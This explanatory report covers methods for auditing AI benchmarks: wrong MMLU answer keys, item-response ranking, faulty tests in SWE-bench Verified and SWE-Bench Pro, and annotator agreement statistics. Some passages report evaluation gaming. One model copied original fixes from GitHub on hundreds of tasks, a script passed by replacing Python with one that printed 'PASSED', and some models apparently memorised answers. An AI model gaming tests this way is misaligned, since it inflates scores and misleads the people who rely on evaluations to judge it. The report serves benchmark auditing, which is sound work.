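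Checking whether models all chose the same alternative to the answer key can help identify wrong labels. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. All 37 missed 160 of the roughly 12,000 questions, but the key was right for most of them. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option against the key, and six of these had a wrong key or more than one correct answer.

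In a December 2026 test, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder applied the same idea to current models, as reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the other had a correct option that neither the key nor the models chose.

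One of the questions asked what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the textbook answer, because the import raises spending by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

So when all twelve models rejected an MMLU key, that was excellent evidence that the key was wrong. But they unanimously rejected only 34 (40%) of the 85 keys in the set that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. An audit that relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51.

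If checking for unanimity finds 40% of all wrong keys and it found 63, the total should be about 63 / 0.40 ≈ 158, or 2.9% of the 5,406 questions. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The 85 known errors must be typical of all the wrong keys. If they are the more blatant ones, unanimity probably catches less than 40% of the rest, and the true total is higher.
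- The 40% must itself be accurate. With only 85 known errors, its 95% interval runs from about 30% to 51%, which puts the total anywhere from about 125 to 210.
- The six unsettled cases must not be wrong keys. If all six were, the estimate would rise to about 173, or 3.2%.
- Both audits must mean the same thing by a wrong key, and their verdicts must be correct.

A firmer minimum, which depends only on the last of these, is 2.1%. It counts the 85 known errors and the 29 new ones, for a total of 114 distinct wrong keys. The 2.9% estimate is consistent with Gema and colleagues' 6.49%, which also includes unclear questions and questions with several right answers.

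### Using weak models as well as strong ones

Unanimity identifies only the clearest cases, but statistical methods from educational testing can rank every question by how suspect its label is, because they also take into account which models miss it. Better models should be more likely to answer a sound question correctly. Suppose five models score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a test, and only the bottom two get one of the questions right. The correlation between success on that question and total score is −0.87, which is a good reason to check the answer key.

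In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues at Stanford (2025) give a general method for finding questions that may be faulty. It starts from an assumption most benchmarks make, that the average score adequately summarizes a model. If so, and if a model's answers are otherwise independent of each other, its chance of success on every question must rise with a single underlying ability. Two quantities that both rise with ability can't be negatively correlated across models. So a question that correlates negatively with other questions, or with the total score, violates the assumption and is worth checking.

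The team flagged 50 questions on each of nine benchmarks and gave them to suitable reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals for the medical sets and a native speaker for a Thai exam. On the benchmark where flagging was most accurate, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. An earlier review had found faults in 88 of the 997 GSM8K questions the team used, so 50 random questions from that set would contain four or five faulty ones on average. The team's reviewer also found 16 faulty GSM8K questions that the earlier review had missed.

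Some of the faults were in the grading. For one GSM8K question, the grader accepted $7 as the total but rejected $7.00. Rereading the answer key would not have exposed this fault, because the key was right. In the Thai exam, text recognition had misread a seven as a similar-looking three, which removed the correct option.

Stanford HAI's news article about the work, *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), misreported two of its figures. It gave 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks, though that was the highest of the nine. It also reported that as many as one in twenty benchmarks was invalid, but the paper's 5% figure refers to questions in GSM8K.

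No single correlation measure found every known error. Precision improved with more models from more developers, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Good questions can also have negative correlations and be wrongly flagged if a test mixes two unrelated skills, because a model that is strong in one may be weak in the other.

### Comparing a ceiling of 1 with a ceiling of 0

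Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ask a sharper question: as models get stronger, do they converge on the key or move away from it? Item response theory describes each question by a curve that gives the chance of matching the key at each level of ability, θ. Their version has four parameters:

P(match) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b sets where on the ability scale the curve rises, and a sets how steeply. The floor c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, for instance by guessing. The ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it. For a sound question, d should be close to 1, however hard the question is.

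Estimating d directly for each question was unreliable because the fit sometimes settled on a poor solution. Land and Bikel therefore fit the curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compare how well each fit explains the answers using the average log-likelihood per model. The suspicion score is the average for d = 0 minus the average for d = 1.

In a simplified case, three of five weak models match the key on a question and none of five strong models do. A curve with a ceiling of 1 can't fall, so its best fit is flat at 30%, with an average log-likelihood of about −0.61. A curve with a ceiling of 0 can start at 60% and fall to 0, which gives about −0.34. The score is the difference, +0.27, so the question goes on the list. If a question were very hard but its key were correct, the few matches would come from the strongest models instead.

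They applied this to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Four of the benchmarks test judgments of which response is better, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. These are the shares of flagged items that were mislabelled, leaving aside those where either answer was acceptable:

| Ranking method | Top 100 | Top 200 |
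|---|---|---|
| Comparison of ceilings | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Disagreement of the ten strongest models | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Disagreement of all models | 80.0% | 73.5% |

Most of the benefit comes from using only the strongest models. Going from all the models to the best ten adds 18 percentage points in the top 200, and the curves add another 3.5, or seven items. When Land and Bikel cut the panel to 15 models, the two better methods tied in the top 100, and with seven models simple disagreement did better than the curves. A team with a dozen models could reasonably skip the curves.

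The method also drops questions on which every ordinary language model gives the same answer, because it can't fit a curve to answers that don't vary. This removes the cases that Yue and Vance studied. Land and Bikel separately inspected by hand the 27 questions that every ordinary model got "wrong".

In their results, too, the error rate among flagged items was much higher than the rate for the whole set. Of the 874 items flagged by a positive score, 81% were flawed, meaning they were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. But there were about 18,300 unflagged items, so roughly 550 of them were flawed, compared with about 710 of the flagged items. The overall rate was therefore between 6% and 7%, and over 40% of the flawed items were never flagged.

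All these percentages depend on who decided that a label was wrong, and that was mostly a model. GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each key and gave a verdict. People reviewed only the top of the list, and they found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a key when either answer was acceptable. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel, but removing it left the ranking almost unchanged, so its own answers had little effect on which keys were flagged. However, if GPT-5.4 shares a mistake with the other strong models, the ranking would flag a sound key and GPT-5.4 would then judge it wrong. The 95% is best read as a high rate of agreement between the ranking and GPT-5.4's verdicts, which are not fully independent.

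### Should models audit their own exam?

The obvious objection to every method since confident learning is that models can make the same mistakes, and they do. In the MMStar audit, when two models both chose an option that the answer key marked wrong, they chose the same one in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the questions. One source of shared mistakes is shared training text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions about published texts, such as EU laws, whose errors were later officially corrected. When the models committed to one version, they gave the erroneous one 45% of the time. All five gave it on three questions, so a panel of these models would have unanimously rejected the correct key on those three.

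*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives a formula for how often a group of models should all agree on the same wrong answer. If all M models err together with probability E, and each erring model picks the same tempting wrong answer with probability s, this happens with probability E × sᴹ. Suppose four models are each wrong 40% of the time and s = 0.5. If their errors were independent, E would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, and they would all agree on a wrong answer 0.16% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, E would rise to 19% and the rate of wrong agreement to 1.2%, more than seven times as high.

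Liu measured how often four models from different developers all gave the same wrong answer. This happened on none of the competition problems from AIME, 3.0% of the graduate science questions in GPQA and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro. These figures treat the published answer keys as correct, so some of the apparent shared errors must come from wrong keys, particularly on MMLU-Pro.

Even a 3% rate of shared errors would make most of the panel's flags false, because wrong keys are rare as well. Suppose 2.9% of keys are wrong and the panel unanimously rejects 40% of them, as on MMLU. That gives 1.2 correct flags per 100 questions. If the panel also agrees on a wrong answer to 3% of the correctly keyed questions, it adds 2.9 false flags, and only 28% of the flagged keys are actually wrong. For 95% to be wrong, the rate of shared errors would have to stay below about 0.06%. Yue and Vance's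 63 out of 63 suggests that current models are close to that rate on MMLU, where most of the questions are now easy for them. The result shouldn't carry over to questions near the limit of what the models can do. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. By the published keys, the agreed answer was wrong 13% of the time on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 79% of the time on the much harder MedXpertQA.

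Land and Bikel's ranking has the same problem with GPQA. They assumed that GPQA's expert-written keys were correct, but their method still flagged six of its 165 questions, one of them in the top 200. On these questions, weak models guessed roughly at random while strong ones settled on a plausible wrong option, and a bad key produces the same pattern. Analysis of the answers alone cannot distinguish a wrong key from a correct one that strong models miss, so a reviewer should check each flagged question before its key is changed.

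The panel members should at least answer separately. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that letting agents running Qwen3-32B consult each other raised the share of medical questions with a unanimous wrong answer from 14.8% to 27.0%. Agreement was a weak sign of correctness before the discussion and barely better than chance afterwards.

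The review works best blind. The auditor mixes the suspect questions with randomly chosen ones without marking which is which, and the reviewers write down their own answers before they see the key or the models' choice. Otherwise a tired expert could easily accept a wrong answer because a dozen models argued for it confidently and well. The random questions show how readily the reviewers find fault, and the errors found in those that no model flagged give an estimate of how many errors the list of suspects missed.

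Nananukul and Kejriwal followed part of this procedure in their audit of medical keys. They shuffled the suspect questions with 60 that every model had answered correctly. They showed the auditor the key, but not which group a question came from or how any model had answered. On 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight of the twelve models had agreed on one alternative. The audit upheld doubts about 59 of those keys, but the auditor's answer matched the models' in only 45 cases. So even where the key was doubtful, the popular alternative was not always a safe replacement. Blinding a model auditor does not remove mistakes that models have in common, so those have to be checked by experts or against the original source of the question.

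Models can also fail as auditors because they have learned the key's mistakes. Land and Bikel noticed this in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model that ranks highly on one of the benchmarks they studied. On preference benchmark items that their method had flagged as wrong, its answers matched the key 78% of the time, against 38% for other reward models. Its developers had trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public preference data, which may have included some of the test items. They may also have tuned it, directly or indirectly, to do well on these benchmarks. The model's answers alone aren't enough to determine which of these happened. Either way, high agreement with keys that other strong models' answers contradict is a reason to distrust a model's score and to leave it off the panel, since under a unanimity rule one such model can keep a wrong key from being flagged.

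## Checking task wording and automatic tests in coding and agent benchmarks

Because many different programs can solve the same problem, coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. These tests are short programs that run the new code and check the results. Passing them is a proxy for the target quantity, which is whether the code does what the task asks. The wording of the task matters as much as the tests, since a solver who can't see the tests must rely almost entirely on the wording.

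### How hidden tests grade a change

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the common format. Its tasks come from open-source projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a programmer has since resolved by changing the code. A model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before that change, and writes its own change, called a patch. The grader then runs two sets of hidden tests, and the patch must pass every test in both. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which checks that the patch hasn't broken something else.

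The tests for the fix usually come from the change that originally resolved the issue. Their purpose was to confirm that one particular fix worked, so they may reject another that works just as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sorts the faults in such tasks into four groups:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require a detail that the task leaves open | Correct patches fail |
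| Underspecified prompt | The task omits a requirement that the tests enforce and a solver couldn't reasonably infer | Correct patches fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested change | Incomplete patches pass |
| Misleading prompt | The wording points to behavior that the tests reject | Patches that follow the instructions fail |

The task pylint-4551 has overly strict tests. In the issue, a user asked for pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code, to use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmer added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a patch solves the problem without a function called `get_annotation`, the tests crash before checking any diagrams.

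The original change behind the task sympy-18199 fixed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, but the task description mentions only the last one. Models often fix that issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the remaining faults. One task was to write a new cache, which saves results for reuse, but the tests covered only its error handling, so a cache that never saved or returned anything would pass. In another, the instructions called for code that accepts one type of web-page object, but the test supplied a different type.

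### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried to remove such tasks in 2024, when three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

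The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that were flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Of these, 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for features that the description left out, and 7 had other faults.

Because this audit covered only tasks that a model failed, it gives only a minimum for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks have no flaws, 82 of 500 (16.4%) are flawed, but some of the 362 probably have flaws too. Tests with low coverage help models pass, so an audit of failed tasks is poorly suited to finding them. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, cite SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests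 had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

Aggarwal and Hu used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for overly strict tests. Both models read the wording and tests of each task and assessed whether every reasonable fix would pass. A task was flagged only if both predicted that some reasonable fixes would fail. On 206 tasks whose status was known from earlier evidence, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It then flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%.

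To check whether the flagged tests had rejected good patches, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen them and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, which would add 33 to 60 tasks (7 to 12 points) to the score of each leading submission. That gain is probably too high, because some of the 61% may be wrong patches that the loosened tests missed. On tasks that neither model had flagged, Claude left the tests alone when it had the choice, but when it had to loosen them, 29% of the failed patches passed.

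### Faulty tests reward models that have seen the answer

A test that requires an unguessable name is nearly impossible for a model given only the issue, but may be easy for one that has memorized the original fix. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a parameter with that name might have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the software being modified.

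OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem statement word for word.

In the formula for wrong answer keys, this kind of exposure raises m, the rate at which a model gets credit on faulty items. A capable model can solve a sound task without having seen the answer, so memory adds less there. Memory helps far more when tests are overly strict, and two equally skilled models can then score differently because one trained on more of the relevant code. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

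### SWE-Bench Pro and the passes that shouldn't exist

That recommendation lasted less than five months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' past attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed:

- In the agent-assisted review, AI agents ran tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real omission from something a solver could work out. A researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
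- In the human review, five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers did not review the 445 unflagged tasks, so any broken tasks among them would raise that figure. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate a model's score with the broken tasks excluded.

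The audit's figures imply that the best model passed some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only sound tasks could score at most 70%. Even if the best model solved every sound task, the other 10.3 points must have come from broken ones, so it passed about a third of them. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, they would supply 63 points and the broken tasks 17.3, so it would have passed 58% of the broken tasks.

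Low-coverage tests are the obvious explanation, since they let incomplete patches pass. But there are too few of them:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Minimum points from broken tasks | 7.7 | 14.4 |
| Tasks whose main fault is low coverage | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Points still unexplained | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Even if the best model passed every task with low-coverage tests, it must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading prompts. An overly strict test rejects many correct patches, but a model may still pass if it happens to choose the same name or error message as the original programmer. Among the sound tasks that Aggarwal and Hu used as a check, their two models flagged four for requiring an unstated detail, yet nearly all the top submissions had passed those four.

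Memorization could also raise scores. In February, OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI attached a warning about memorization to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score in its launch material, and that Anthropic reported similar signs for Claude Opus 4.7.

A model can also look up the answer. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the original fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are worth 15.6 points, which is more than is needed to explain the puzzle, although it isn't known how many of them were broken tasks. A copied fix will normally pass even the strictest test, because the test came with the original fix.

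Dan and colleagues then repaired the benchmark. They fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), but that figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30% because more than half of the changes dealt with the grading software or the computing environment, and many of those were precautionary or technical. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, so at most four of them can be impossible to pass. The score is much weaker evidence that the tests are thorough, since a model can pass low-coverage tests with an incomplete patch.

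### Auditing 168 benchmarks with an AI agent

Hiring engineers to check tasks is too expensive for most benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheaper auditor called Auto Benchmark Audit, which costs about 60 cents per task. One agent gathers the files for each task, and another, running Claude Opus 4.7, looks for faults in the instructions, the environment and the grading. The second agent assesses whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the prompt, could reliably produce something the tests would accept. A gap counts as a minor issue if an expert could bridge it with some effort, and as a major issue if no amount of expertise would be enough.

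The team ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major issues in 25.7% of them. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and in safety and alignment (42.2%). Safety benchmarks often use model judges and rubrics for grading, which leave more room for error than checking a numerical answer does.

Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, provided the best check on the auditor because its maintainers had independently proposed a set of fixes. Wang and colleagues broke these down into 21 issues, of which the auditor had found 14, or 17 counting partial matches. They also reviewed 56 of the auditor's major findings by hand and found that 73% were right and 91% were at least partly right. Precision was higher, at 92%, for 25 findings on SWE-bench Verified where the auditor had also read records of models' attempts.

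At that precision, the auditor is useful for identifying tasks that may be flawed, but its rates are only rough estimates. The 25.7% comes from an audit that did not use records of attempts, and that version also missed many flawed tasks. It flagged 57 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, even counting those with minor issues, whereas OpenAI's engineers had confirmed flaws in 82.

The 42.2% figure for safety benchmarks needs particular caution. The 56 findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, none of them a safety benchmark. Three of the 22 safety benchmarks account for 30% of the tasks with major issues in that group, and the auditor flagged nearly every task it read in them (115 of 116 in one case). Either those benchmarks have a fault throughout their design or the auditor misunderstood how they work. Someone should check which explanation is right before quoting 42.2% as the share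 of broken safety tests.

Wang and colleagues also recalculated leaderboards without the flagged tasks. Average scores rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. The top three entries on SWE-bench Verified kept their ranks, while some lower entries moved by up to eight places.

Those gains are weak evidence that the tasks were faulty, because removing any tasks that models tend to fail will raise scores. If a model passes 80 of 100 sound tasks and someone deletes ten of its failures, its score rises to 89%. The team did check whether the auditor was only flagging failures, and found that it also flagged many tasks that agents had passed. Still, regrading the same patches with corrected tests, as Aggarwal and Hu did, is a better way to measure how much faulty tests affect scores.

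### Comparing the parts of a task with each other

Many faults are visible only when a reviewer compares two parts of a task. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present BenchGuard, a method that gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment and has it look for contradictions. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed, although nine subject experts had helped check the tasks. One task told the solver to analyze one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution read a different file. Another asked for a list of drugs in chemical notation, but the grader searched for their ordinary names.

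Tu and colleagues also tested it on 50 biology tasks that experts had already re-reviewed, revising 17 of them to address 24 distinct issues. Five models together identified 20 of these issues for under $15, while the best single model identified 13. The five models also produced 383 findings for someone to read, many of them duplicates or matters of taste.

All five models detected that one reference solution dropped two samples without reporting it. The experts had not mentioned this, probably because people who know the intended solution find it hard to see what the instructions leave out. A person or model new to the task can find such omissions more easily.

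### An order of checks for a new task

A team adding a task to a benchmark can start with the cheapest checks and save expert time for the cases that need it.

1. Run the reference solution, then run an empty patch. The reference solution must pass and the empty patch must fail, as Dan and colleagues confirmed for all 642 of their tasks. Running the reference solution several times also exposes tests that fail at random. This check catches missing software and broken graders, but it can't reveal an overly strict test, since the reference solution has every detail the test wants.

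2. Try alternative correct solutions. Give the wording to a programmer who has seen neither the tests nor the reference solution, and see whether their work passes. Dan and colleagues required this of every instruction they repaired after a flag. In pylint-4551, it would probably have exposed the unstated function name straight away. One success doesn't prove that all correct solutions pass, so it is worth having two or three people try.

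3. Submit deliberately wrong solutions. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, did this with an office task in which an agent must tell managers what some equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Replies with the right totals and the opposite budget verdict got full marks. The wrong solutions should include cheating. Under SWE-Bench Pro's original setup, a script could pass without editing any source code by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Grading the patch in a fresh copy of the environment prevents that. If a wrong solution passes, the team should add a test, but carefully. In two cases that *TestJack* (2026) describes, every attempt failed a newly added test because the prompt was ambiguous, and the attempts themselves were fine.

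4. Read the failure traces, which are the records of what a model did and where the tests rejected it. Several strong models failing in the same way is a warning sign. In a tax benchmark that Xiao and Cai examined, the grader deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as about $26 million. Correcting this raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 points for each of three models. Some passes deserve reading too, because a model that remembers the answer, as GPT-5.2 did on django-14725, leaves no failure to investigate.

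5. Let people settle the disputed cases. When engineers reviewed the 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged in SWE-Bench Pro, they rejected the flags on 45. They also have to choose the remedy. If the wording omits a fair requirement, they can add it, but if a test depends on how the original programmer happened to write the code, stating that detail would give away the solution, so the test has to change or the task has to go. Any edit sends the task back to the first check. Publishing the verdict on each task lets others dispute it and rescore old results.

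## Measuring how far annotators agree and why they differ

In audits of answer keys and tests, people usually settle the disputed cases, but two people may settle the same case differently. A team can measure how often this happens by having several annotators label the same items independently. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes how, once agreement looks good enough, the annotators may divide up the rest of the data to save time and money. Agreement on the shared items is then the only evidence of how reliable the remaining labels are, and there may be thousands of them, each from one person.

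### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way, and some of it is due to chance. If two doctors each picked 90% of a medical assistant's answers at random and called them safe, they would still agree on about 82% of the answers (0.9² + 0.1²).

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement. Pe is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator used each label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

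Now suppose the two doctors do read the answers, in two batches of 100:

| | Mostly safe batch | Evenly mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both call it safe | 80 | 42 |
| Both call it unsafe | 5 | 43 |
| Only doctor A calls it safe | 8 | 8 |
| Only doctor B calls it safe | 7 | 7 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78.1% | 50.0% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |

In the mostly safe batch, doctor A calls 88 answers safe and doctor B calls 87 safe, so Pe is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.7812. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. In the mixed batch, each doctor splits the answers almost evenly, so Pe is 0.5 and kappa is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.70.

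Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and reassigned at random. For the mostly safe batch, Do is 0.15, De is 0.22 and alpha is 0.32. When two annotators label everything, alpha is close but not identical to Cohen's kappa, because kappa calculates expected disagreement from each annotator's own mix of labels, while alpha uses the pooled labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes the two as equivalent in this case.

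Alpha's main attraction is flexibility. It works with any number of annotators and with gaps in the ratings, and it can count some disagreements as worse than others. With squared distances on a five-point scale, for example, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. The usual choices are these:

| Situation | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, unordered labels, no gaps | Cohen's kappa |
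| Three or more annotators, unordered labels, equally many ratings per item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Two annotators, ordered scale, no gaps | Weighted kappa |
| Any number of annotators, missing ratings, ordered or unordered labels | Krippendorff's alpha |

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, needed alpha for two of these reasons: their annotators rated the similarity of pairs of model answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and only three of the eight annotators rated each pair. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Even on meaning, two annotators' ratings were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time, so a low alpha doesn't necessarily mean that annotators' ratings are far apart.

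### How the mix of labels changes kappa

The same level of skill could produce both of the doctors' kappas. Suppose each doctor labels any answer correctly 92% of the time and their mistakes are independent. If 5% of the answers are truly unsafe, a typical batch of 100 will have about 80 that both call safe, 5 that both call unsafe and 15 on which they disagree. If half the answers are unsafe, the counts will be close to those of the mixed batch, and kappa will be more than twice as high solely because the mix of answers has changed.

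The low kappa is still useful to the company. In the first batch, there were 20 answers that at least one doctor called unsafe, and both doctors called 5 of those unsafe. On the same assumptions, about 62% of the answers that at least one doctor calls unsafe would actually be safe. This matters a great deal if the company wants to collect unsafe answers, and much less if it wants to know roughly how often the assistant is safe.

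*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that kappa also becomes unstable when one label dominates, because chance agreement gets close to raw agreement. If the doctors had agreed that two of their disputed answers in each batch were unsafe, one that each doctor had originally called safe, kappa would have risen from 0.31 to 0.44 in the mostly safe batch but only from 0.70 to 0.74 in the mixed one. In an extreme case from *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and kappa was 0.00 for both. Kappa is zero when only one rater gives every item the same label, because chance agreement then equals raw agreement. If both raters give every item that same label, the formula is strictly zero divided by zero.

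Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, it sets Pe = 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of one label. The idea is that annotators agree by chance only when they guess, and a lopsided mix of labels suggests that they rarely had to guess. For the mostly safe batch, p is 0.875, Pe falls to 0.22 and AC1 is 0.81. For the mixed batch, AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa.

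Fleiss' kappa and AC1 differed widely in Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues' *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks. For each of five languages, three annotators judged whether 100 exam and quiz questions depended on local or cultural knowledge. The Danish questions came from citizenship and residence tests, so nearly all of them did, and 277 of the 300 ratings were "culturally sensitive". All three annotators agreed on 84% of these questions, and AC1 was 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.51.

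We can reproduce both results. The average agreement between two Danish annotators was 0.893. Chance agreement is 0.858 under Fleiss' kappa and 0.142 under AC1, so kappa leaves very little room for agreement above chance. By kappa, the Danish annotators appear to agree least of the five groups, even though the Norwegians agreed unanimously on far fewer questions (65%).

Both AC1 and kappa are informative about the Danish questions. The published counts imply that 18 of these questions were called culturally neutral by at least one annotator, and that all three annotators agreed on only two of those. AC1 reflects how seldom the annotators disagreed overall, while kappa reflects how poorly they agreed on which questions were neutral. That poor agreement is a problem for anyone who wants to study the neutral questions.

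Safety labels are often this lopsided. Nearly every label for refusal can be "no", so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. Publishing the full table of counts is even better, because readers can then calculate agreement on the rare label.

### Why there is no good pass mark

Many teams judge kappa against a fixed scale from "poor" to "almost perfect" that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement.

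Two sets of labels can have nearly the same kappa but very different rates of disagreement. In *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models classified chatbots' answers about disputed inventions, such as the radio. The models agreed 97.0% of the time on whether an answer presented one inventor as settled fact, which few answers did, and kappa was 0.60. On a finer three-level scale, they agreed 79.1% of the time and kappa was 0.61. Under a pass mark for kappa, the two sets of labels would count as equally good, although the models disagreed seven times as often on the three-level scale.

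Small samples make a pass mark even less meaningful. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts rated one quality of the replies with a weighted kappa of 0.40 and an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The interval includes both near-chance agreement and agreement high enough to pass comfortably.

How much agreement is enough also depends on how the labels will be used. A researcher comparing two models' average ratings can tolerate noisy labels if there are many of them and the noise doesn't favour either model. A hospital deciding about a single answer can't average out the noise. James notes proposals to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks based on replication, and this seems better. If a second team of annotators with the same guidelines would reach the same conclusion, the labels are good enough for that conclusion, whatever the kappa.

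### Finding out why annotators differ

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) objects to the word "disagreement" because it implies that the annotators can't all be right. It uses "human label variation" for plausible differences, as opposed to errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces differences to the data, the task or the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic variation. For someone who has to repair a dataset, four causes are worth telling apart, because each needs a different remedy:

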